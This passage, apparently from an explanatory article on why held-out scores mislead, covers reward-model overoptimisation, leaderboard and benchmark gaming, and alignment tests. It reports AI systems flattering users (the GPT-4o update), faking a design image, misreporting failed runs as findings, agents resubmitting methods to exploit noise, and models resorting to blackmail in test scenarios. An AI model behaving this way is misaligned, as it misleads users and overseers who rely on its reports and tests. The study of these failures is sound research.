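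Weighting also can't detect a change in how the outcome depends on the input. Suppose the second hospital uses a different scanner for group 2 and corrects its images to look the same as before, but the correction erases the detail that model B relies on. B's error on group 2 rises from 15% to 50%, which brings its overall error to 28.5%. The weighted score is still 11%, so B still appears better than A, whose error is 22%. The developer can't detect the problem from the unlabelled images, because their distribution is exactly as expected. Robust validation allows for a changed relation only if the change is small enough to fall within the chosen range.

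A group absent from the source data is easier to notice. In the building dataset used by Lawal and colleagues, the training designs had glazing of at most 25%, and the target designs had 40%. Two methods based on decision trees predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre at 40%, the same value they had learned at 25%. The true average was 25.4. Testing on held-out buildings with at most 25% glazing could not have revealed the error, but a classifier trained to tell source from target would separate the two sets perfectly. The developer would then know to collect outcomes for highly glazed buildings before trusting any score for them.

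## Why do held-out scores fail once a model is optimised against them?

In the cases so far, the shift came from outside the model, such as a new hospital, a change of season or a different kind of building, but training can also cause a shift. Chatbot developers first train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers, and then train a language model to earn higher scores. They validate the reward model on answers collected beforehand. Training then moves the language model's answers towards whatever scores highly, including anything the reward model overrates.

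### Training and validating a reward model

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard method.

1. Collect prompts with two answers each. A person, an automatic check or another model marks the better answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected".
2. Train a network to give every answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r(x, y)*, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer was chosen:

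$$P(y_1\text{ beats }y_2)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

3. Score pairs held back from training. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

A one-point lead corresponds to a 73% chance of being chosen, and a three-point lead to 95%. Accuracy depends only on the order, not on the size of the lead.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes *N* answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. It usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$, so the trained model $\pi$ maximises

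$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two models write the same answers equally often, and it grows as those frequencies move apart. A small $\beta$ lets the trained model move further from the other model.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during this training the reward model scores only the language model's current answers. If those differ substantially from the benchmark's answers, benchmark accuracy may be misleading.

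### How a 0.1% error can take over

Suppose one answer in 2,000 has a serious flaw, such as a confident claim backed by an invented reference. People would rank these flawed answers last, but the reward model scores them highest. It ranks all other pairs of answers correctly. A random pair contains exactly one flawed answer about 0.1% of the time, so the reward model is 99.9% accurate. A validation set of 1,000 pairs would contain one error on average, and 37% of such sets would contain none.

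With best-of-$N$ sampling, the reward model picks a bad answer whenever at least one of the $N$ answers is bad, which happens with probability $1-0.9995^N$.

| Answers drawn per prompt | Bad answers among those picked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% |
| 16 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 39% |
| 10,000 | 99.3% |

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without a huge number of draws. The model that maximises the penalised score writes each answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Suppose all the bad answers have the same score, and all the others score 0.5 points lower. This slight lead gives a bad answer a 62% chance of being chosen over one of the others. With $\beta$ = 0.05, the value Malik and colleagues used, the odds of a bad answer rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and bad answers go from 0.05% of the output to 92%. Every training step moves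 the model towards this optimum, though real training may stop well short of it.

Where the errors fall matters more than how many there are. A second reward model might get 10% of pairs wrong, but only pairs in which both answers are mediocre. The answers it scores highest would still be good, so a language model trained against it would do well. However, the first reward model would score almost ten points higher on held-out accuracy.

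### When a low error is enough

A short calculation shows what it would take for a low validation error to guarantee good results. Let $r^*(y)$ be an answer's true value, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average distance between *r* and $r^*$ on the validation data. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true value of the answers from model $\pi$. Consider only language models that write no answer more than *C* times as often as it occurs in the validation data, so that *C* is the largest importance weight. If $\hat\pi$ has the highest average score among these models and $\pi^*$ has the highest average true value, then

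$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2C\varepsilon$$

Each error counts at most $C$ times as much as it did in validation, so the average error on either model's answers is at most $C\varepsilon$. The reward model scores $\hat\pi$ at least as high as $\pi^*$, so $\hat\pi$ can be worse than $\pi^*$ by at most the sum of the two average errors, $2C\varepsilon$.

Without a limit on *C*, the guarantee no longer holds. For any set of bad answers that makes up a tiny share of the validation data, a reward model could score those answers slightly above all others and be exactly right about the rest. The rarer the bad answers are, the smaller the average error, but a language model that maximises the score will write only these answers. Requiring the data to include every possible answer would not help in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows more than 10<sup>469</sup> answers of 100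 fragments, and no validation set can cover them.

Best-of-*N* sampling can make an answer at most *N* times as common as it was, because the picked answer must be among the *N* drawn. In the example, true values lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon$ is about 0.0005, so best-of-16 can lose at most 2 × 16 × 0.0005 = 0.016. Reinforcement learning made the bad answers about 1,800 times as common, which raises the bound to 1.8. That bound guarantees nothing, because the loss cannot exceed 1 on this scale.

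Importance weighting, which can correct a validation score for a known shift, is little help here. The weights depend on the trained language model, which doesn't exist until training ends, and answers missing from the validation data can't be reweighted. The developer can ask people to judge the new answers and then update the reward model, but further training will change the answers again.

### The rise and fall of true reward

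Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in a synthetic setting. They let a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judges, so they could check the true reward throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives their formula for it:

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta'\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

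Here $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data ($\beta'$ is not the penalty above). The true reward rises until $d=e^{\alpha/\beta'-1}$, then falls, returning to its starting level at *e* (about 2.7) times that distance.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which raising the proxy reward lowers the true one. Developers can't detect this stage from the reward model's own score, because that score is still rising. They also can't use the formula to predict how much more data would delay the peak. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but, as *Revisiting scaling laws* notes, found no explicit law for its effect.

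Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The 2024 paper found the same rise and fall with these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for quality. Correcting for answer length, a common shortcut to a high score, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, since a simple quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula. Both studies used another model in place of human judges, so their results can't show when people would start to dislike the answers.

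### How well do benchmarks predict the trained model?

A developer choosing a reward model needs to know whether a better benchmark score will lead to a better language model. Malik and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. In most of the benchmark, a reward model picks the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best reward model scored 84.1%.

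Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick from 16 answers per question in seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result on these tests. The score was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning, which they tried with 17 reward models. Low scores gave a rough warning of poor results. But among reward models built on the same base as the language model and trained on similar prompts, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Reward models built on a different base did much worse, and even top scorers often failed to improve the language model. The researchers therefore advise developers to use a top-scoring reward model's recipe in their own setup instead of the model itself.

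*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had found the same contrast with an earlier benchmark. Accuracy generally tracked results better for best-of-N than for PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce language models of quite different quality. The limit on *C* may partly explain this, especially since these experiments used no KL penalty.

Two papers report correlations for reinforcement learning. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict, and compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that also checks the reasons. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge answers by individual users' preferences, and compares its own benchmark with two others.

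| Source | Benchmark score | Correlation with best-of-N results | Correlation with reinforcement learning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.87 | Low |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy of verdicts, three benchmarks | | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *R-Align* | Verdicts and reasons, same benchmarks | | 0.92 to 0.96 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own benchmark (rank correlation) | 0.26 | 0.37 |
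| *Personalized RewardBench* | Two other benchmarks (rank correlation) | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.03 and 0.14 |

The *R-Align* result makes sense, because a reward model that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason is likely to go wrong when the answers change. But *R-Align* both proposes the stricter score and reports its success, so the correlations above 0.9 need confirmation from another team.

*Personalized RewardBench* provides weaker evidence. Its rank correlations are all odd multiples of 1/35, as they would be if it ranked six reward models, and with only six a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The paper also reports a measure that gives most weight to the top of the ranking, and its benchmark scores 0.92 on this measure for best-of-N. However, one of the other benchmarks scores 0.66 on the same measure with a rank correlation of only 0.09, so a score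 that looks high can occur even when the ranking is almost random.

The 0.87 figure comes from reward models of widely varying quality, so it is little help in choosing between finalists with similar scores. The same is true of the lines relating accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, passed most of its checks and still failed. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

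OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers.

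Before OpenAI launched the update, its offline evaluations, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by users' ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. No evaluation used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the good scores against the testers' unease and decided to launch the update.

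The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward signal because both were proxies based on users' immediate reactions, so they shared a source of error. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter more, and users in a short test may well prefer it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

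Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models before launch.

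The episode fits the theory, but it doesn't measure overoptimisation. OpenAI published no scores for the two versions, and it called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI had also changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs signal.

### Code that passes its tests

Automated code tests are less susceptible to flattery than people, but they can also miss things that matter. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a fix, and an automated grader runs tests to decide whether it works. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, asked four active maintainers of three of these projects whether they would accept such fixes.

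The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also approved only 68% of 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so 34% approval becomes a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points below the automated grader's, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

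Some rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's standards, which the tests don't measure. Others broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The mix of these faults differed between models, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models in the study. Such a difference can change which model a developer should choose.

The gap does not show that these models cannot write acceptable code. They had one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The gap also does not show that training against tests caused the failures, because the study did not compare models with more and less of that training. METR found weak evidence that the maintainers' scores were also improving 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated ones. With only the leading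 models included, that difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that tests taken from a project may check for one particular change and so reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed fixes that the automated grader had rejected, covering 27 problems, and found valid fixes for only one problem.

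### A tied index and a 17-point gap

Newer models show a similar divergence on a broader range of work. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on this index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work. Graded by hand against the standard for Epoch's employees, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the standard.

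Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain the grading in *We tried to automate Epoch*, their report on an earlier round. Each task has a list of requirements, and the score is the share that the output meets. A score of 65% still means a failed task, because Epoch would reject or revise the same work from a person. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their word budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

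In the earlier round, in October, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The two tied at 65% when graded by hand. So models with similar index scores did equally good work in October but not in November. Fable 5.1 also led on software engineering, by 167 to 164, which the overall index did not show.

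The 17-point gap is a rough estimate. The October round had 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the November round had about as many, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A real gap would still be likely, but it could be anywhere from a few points to about 30. All the tasks come from one organisation, so another employer might rank the models differently.

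The average also can't show how much of Epoch's work AI could take over. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test difficult, but it lowers the average. The scores also don't show why benchmarks and real work diverge. Hong and colleagues give several possible reasons, including that developers sometimes train models for the benchmarks and that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. Favouring such tasks could produce a gap even if nobody had optimised for the benchmark.

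Low scores on real work can also rise quickly. The Remote Labor Index is a test made of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The best success rate on it rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026 (Import AI, 2026).

Human grading of such projects is slow, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains why the index still relies on people rather than a model. One model submitted a convincing picture of a three-dimensional design, and only someone who opened the project file and inspected the geometry could tell that it was fake. An AI judge that can't reliably operate the design software would miss this. If a developer trained a model on that judge's verdicts, the judge would become a reward model and would give convincing fakes some of its highest scores.

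## Should a test of the real goal be trained on, selected on or kept back?

Some tests are harder to fool than a reward model, such as having an expert open the design file instead of looking at the picture. A developer with such a test can train models to pass it, use it to choose between finished models, or save it for a final check after making every other choice.

AI safety researchers debated this question in 2025 using an example. A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, one that pursues the goals its developers intend, but only one idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. A small change is enough to make a misaligned model that fails the test pass it while staying misaligned.

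Suppose the developer leaves the test out of training and discards every finished model that fails it. Let *A* mean that a model is aligned and *T* that it passes. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a passing model is aligned:

$$P(A\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid A)\,P(A)}{P(T\mid A)\,P(A)+P(T\mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.1\times 0.9}=50\%$$

Out of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. The other 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too.

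If training penalises models for failing the test, the chance that a passing model is aligned may stay near 10%. This figure assumes, without proof, that training makes hardly any misaligned models aligned and instead gets those that would have failed to pass, since that is the smallest change. Nearly every model then passes, so passing is almost no evidence of alignment. Similarly, a stranger who can translate a sentence into French on the spot probably speaks French, but if you advertise a prize for translating that sentence, anyone can look up the answer first.

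### Shared causes and the cost of retraining

The 50% figure assumes that each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success. But real attempts come from the same researchers, use similar data and share the same gaps in knowledge. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be fairly easy, so that 20% of the ideas work, or hard, so that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if alignment is hard, a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a misaligned model that passes, so across both cases, trying until a model passes yields an aligned one only 35% of the time. A model that passes after ten failures has only a 19% chance of being aligned, because the failures suggest that alignment is hard.

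Retraining is also expensive. In the original example 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get one that does. A developer who can afford only three attempts has a 55% chance that none passes, and gains little from the test if it releases a failing model. It may be cheaper to test partly trained models, or to use small trial runs to learn which ideas to drop.

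Selection also achieves little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, passing the test raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. Combining tests can help if their errors are independent. Two such tests, each as good as the one in the first example, would raise the chance from 10% to 90%, but two tests that miss the same misaligned models would not.

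Nobody knows the pass rates exactly. Researchers can estimate them by deliberately training misaligned models and counting how many fail the test, although planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.

### When training on the test is better

One reply in the 2025 debate writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(A\mid T)}{P(\neg A\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid A)}{P(T\mid \neg A)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(\neg A)}$$

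The last fraction is the odds that a model is aligned before testing, and the fraction before it measures the strength of the test. Training on the test usually weakens it, but may also produce more aligned models. The second effect is most plausible early in training, when a model may be unable to fake the right behaviour and its values may still be easy to shape. The table compares the original example with one invented case for each side.

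| | Aligned before the test | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test left out of training | 10% | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Training mainly teaches models to pass | 15% | 99% | 90% | 16% |
| Training also makes many models aligned | 40% | 99% | 33% | 67% |

In the last case, training on the test gives a better result and needs fewer than two attempts on average. If the test becomes worthless once it is trained on, training has to raise the odds of alignment ninefold, from 1:9 to 1:1, to match selection. Which case applies depends on the test and the training method, so the argument alone can't settle the choice.

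### What repeated selection does to a held-out set

Developers rarely draw models at random until one passes. They keep the highest scorer and use past scores to decide what to try next, which gradually uses up the held-out set. Suppose every model guesses the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions. In a simulation, the best score would average:

| Models compared | Best score on the held-out set | The same model on new questions |
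|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 52.4% | 50% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56.1% | 50% |

Picking the best model on a held-out set inflates its score to a limited extent, but combining many chance results from that set inflates the score much more. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes unrelated to the label. The analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier that took a vote of the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the held-out set but could do no better than 50% on new data.

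Picking the best of 10,000 guessers on a held-out set of that size would give an accuracy of only about 52%. Each attribute the analyst kept was, by luck, about 50.6% accurate on the held-out set, and 500 such advantages add up. Cross-validation would not have helped, because the analyst would still have used the same data to check the attributes and to score the classifier.

### The reusable holdout

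Dwork and colleagues' remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a model is.

1. Thresholdout computes the answer on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, it returns the training answer. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
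3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Let *m* be the number of questions, *B* the budget, $\tau$ the largest error allowed and $\beta$ the allowed chance of exceeding it. Until the budget runs out, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true value for the population, with probability at least 1 − $\beta$, if the number of held-out cases is at least of the order of

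$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\times\min\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}$$

The guarantee holds even when the analyst bases each question on all the earlier answers. The budget limits how often the analyst can overfit and be corrected. If it stays the same, going from 100 questions to a million only slightly more than doubles the number of cases needed. Raising the budget increases that number more steeply.

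With Thresholdout, the analyst in the simulation no longer overfitted the held-out set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about four points. When 20 of the attributes were weakly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier. The simulations used a tighter error limit than the proof supports at that sample size.

Thresholdout's guarantee applies only to the population and the outcome in the held-out data, so the method can't correct for a distribution shift or a poor proxy.

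### Why reused benchmarks have mostly held up

Researchers have reused public test sets for years without such protection. To measure the damage, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Let $L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ be a model's error on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ its error on the populations behind them. The difference has three parts:

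$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_D)}_{\text{overfitting to the test}}+\underbrace{(L_D-L_{D'})}_{\text{different population}}+\underbrace{(L_{D'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

Chance accounts for only about one point in either direction. Models with higher original scores, which were generally the newer ones, lost less. If overfitting explained the rest of the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, because researchers had developed them after more years of tuning on the same images. Each additional point on the old test set corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. The ranking hardly changed, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. Some models with similar scores did change places. The fourth-ranked ImageNet model came first on the new set, although it and the previous leader both scored 72.2%.

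Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of tuning on the test set. They trained 36,000 models on five datasets and picked the best of 30 random hyperparameter settings by either validation or test accuracy. Selecting by test accuracy inflated the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small set of sentence pairs. The ranking of eight network designs stayed the same on three datasets, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two. In almost half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same settings.

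Fregonara and colleagues want researchers to report test-set tuning openly. Their results suggest that this tuning does little harm when everyone does it in the same way, but someone who tunes only their own model on the test set gets an unfair advantage. They also note that a single random search is much milder than years of test-set reuse by a whole field.

AI agents can run hundreds of experiments on one validation set. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested whether this makes overfitting worse. On eight datasets, the agents' validation scores closely tracked their scores on unseen data. The agents did equally well when they were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best.

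Bertran and colleagues' explanation is that successful strategies are simple enough to describe briefly, and a short description can't carry much information about individual validation examples. In 38 of 41 cases, a new agent given only the training data and a description of at most 32 tokens (words or word fragments) came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

The agents did overfit when they had direct access to the validation examples and were told to maximise the score at all costs. Validation results were more than 10% better than results on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. New agents working from short descriptions could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and failed on six of the other 64. A developer who suspects overfitting could therefore ask a new agent to reproduce the result without the validation data.

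### Hidden attempts and many criteria

Public leaderboards are less trustworthy when companies can hide their failed attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers, let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the final version's score. In its simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tested 27 variants of Llama 4 before one release.

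How much this helps depends on how similar the variants are. If *k* variants are equally good, their scores have standard error $\sigma$ and any two scores have correlation $\rho$, then under Yang and Chen's model the best score is too high by an average of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;e_k$$

where $e_k$ is the average maximum of *k* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 variants, $e_k$ is about 2.0. With a standard error of one point, the best score is therefore two points too high if the variants' errors are unrelated. In one family of models, Yang and Chen estimated the correlation at 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole exam subjects. These figures give 1.5 and 0.6 points.

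Outsiders can't see the hidden variants, so Yang and Chen calculate, for each level of correlation, how many there could be before a published lead stopped being statistically significant. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 of 394 comparisons between a model and the one ranked just below it showed no statistically significant difference, even before allowing for hidden variants.

A leaderboard that ranks models on many criteria is also easier to overfit. With a single score, developers who respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far learn little from most submissions. The Ladder (Blum and Hardt, 2015) enforces this by publishing a new score only after such an improvement. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out that with many criteria, far more submissions can be the best at something. They prove that the test set size needed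 for *k* submissions grows like log *k* if the number of criteria is fixed, but like √*k* if the number of criteria is proportional to log *k*. For a million submissions, log *k* is about 14 and √*k* is 1,000.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, which had five to ten criteria, by making thousands of submissions to each. In one setup, the leaderboard showed a submission's results on every criterion unless an earlier submission had beaten it on all of them. The attacker then came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials. This fell to 49% when the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this happens in ordinary development.

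### Test questions in the training data

Copying test questions into the training data is the most extreme way to train on a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public language models on 20 benchmarks. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, answered a question and then wrote out other questions from the same benchmark word for word, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming problems in one benchmark and 85% of the science questions in another.

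When the paper counted every leaked question as wrong, the model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four. Its original first place can't be trusted, but the correction is too harsh to give a fair ranking either. It leaves the model with 4% on the programming problems, some of which it could surely have solved without seeing them before.

Developers can also train on new examples that resemble the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats this as a separate problem and describes the warning sign as high scores that do not carry over to altered tasks. In the paper's tests, the success rates of two recent models fell by 13 and 16 points on slightly changed versions of 89 familiar coding tasks.

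### Training on cases like the test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training at Anthropic. Their test puts a model in fictional situations where it can pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They generated tens of thousands of similar situations and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model resisted the temptation. They also tried different data, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

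| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. The advice data worked well only after Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misaligned behaviour on the test was 19%.

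Training on similar dilemmas therefore resembles the case in which models learn to pass the test without becoming much more aligned. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) warns that repeating safety training whenever an evaluation finds a failure can overfit to that evaluation and may even teach a model to hide its misalignment. The advice data suggest that it is better to train on material related to the goal but unlike the test, so that passing the test remains good evidence.

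The experiments do not show that training on a test always fails. The comparison covers a few models from one company and one kind of test, and rewarding models for passing a test that is harder to game might make them more aligned. The audits also cover a finite list of behaviours, so the advice may have improved what they measure more than alignment in general. The researchers checked many datasets against the same test, which made it their validation set. The 1% for the best dataset may therefore be slightly optimistic, and the audits are better evidence.

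Released models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained only two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on dilemmas like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways.

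### Separate tests for training, selection and the final check

A developer with several tests can use them for different purposes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. For each failure, the agents tried to improve a model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then picked one of the leading methods by its score on another benchmark, which the agents never saw. For the final check they ran Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model and that they hadn't used to choose the method.

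The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods did better in almost all audits. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Using several benchmarks made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one, especially because the combined score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

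The best score on the agents' own benchmarks is still too high, because it is the highest of about 150 noisy results. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope that noise would raise its score. This was one of the main forms of cheating that the researchers found, in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, and they excluded those runs. The Petri results avoid this bias only as long as nobody acts on them. If a developer sees a poor audit, changes the method and runs the audit again, Petri becomes a validation set, and the final check needs a new test.

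## What can be learned only by testing where the model is used?

A fresh test set removes the effects of repeated selection, but it still consists of past records. Whether a model works in a particular hospital also depends on the patients there, the data available when it runs, and what the staff do with its predictions. Four kinds of evidence come progressively closer to these conditions.

| Evidence | Differences it can reveal | Differences it can miss |
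|---|---|---|
| Another site's records | Shortcuts that fail outside the source data; a poor outcome measure, if the new site records a better one | Faults that both sites share |
| Later records from the site of use | Changes in patients, equipment or record-keeping | Local shortcuts that still work; inputs that arrive too late for a live prediction |
| Silent running, in which the model scores live patients but staff don't see the scores | Late or missing inputs; the real number of alerts | How staff respond; outcomes that nobody records |
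| Randomised use | Whether using the model changes the outcome measured | Which step failed; harm to small groups |

The order suits a hospital that is testing a model for its own use, but a developer selling to new hospitals learns more from testing at other sites than from testing on later records from the original site.

### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network in Indiana. They trained neural networks on the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays, separately and together, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing.

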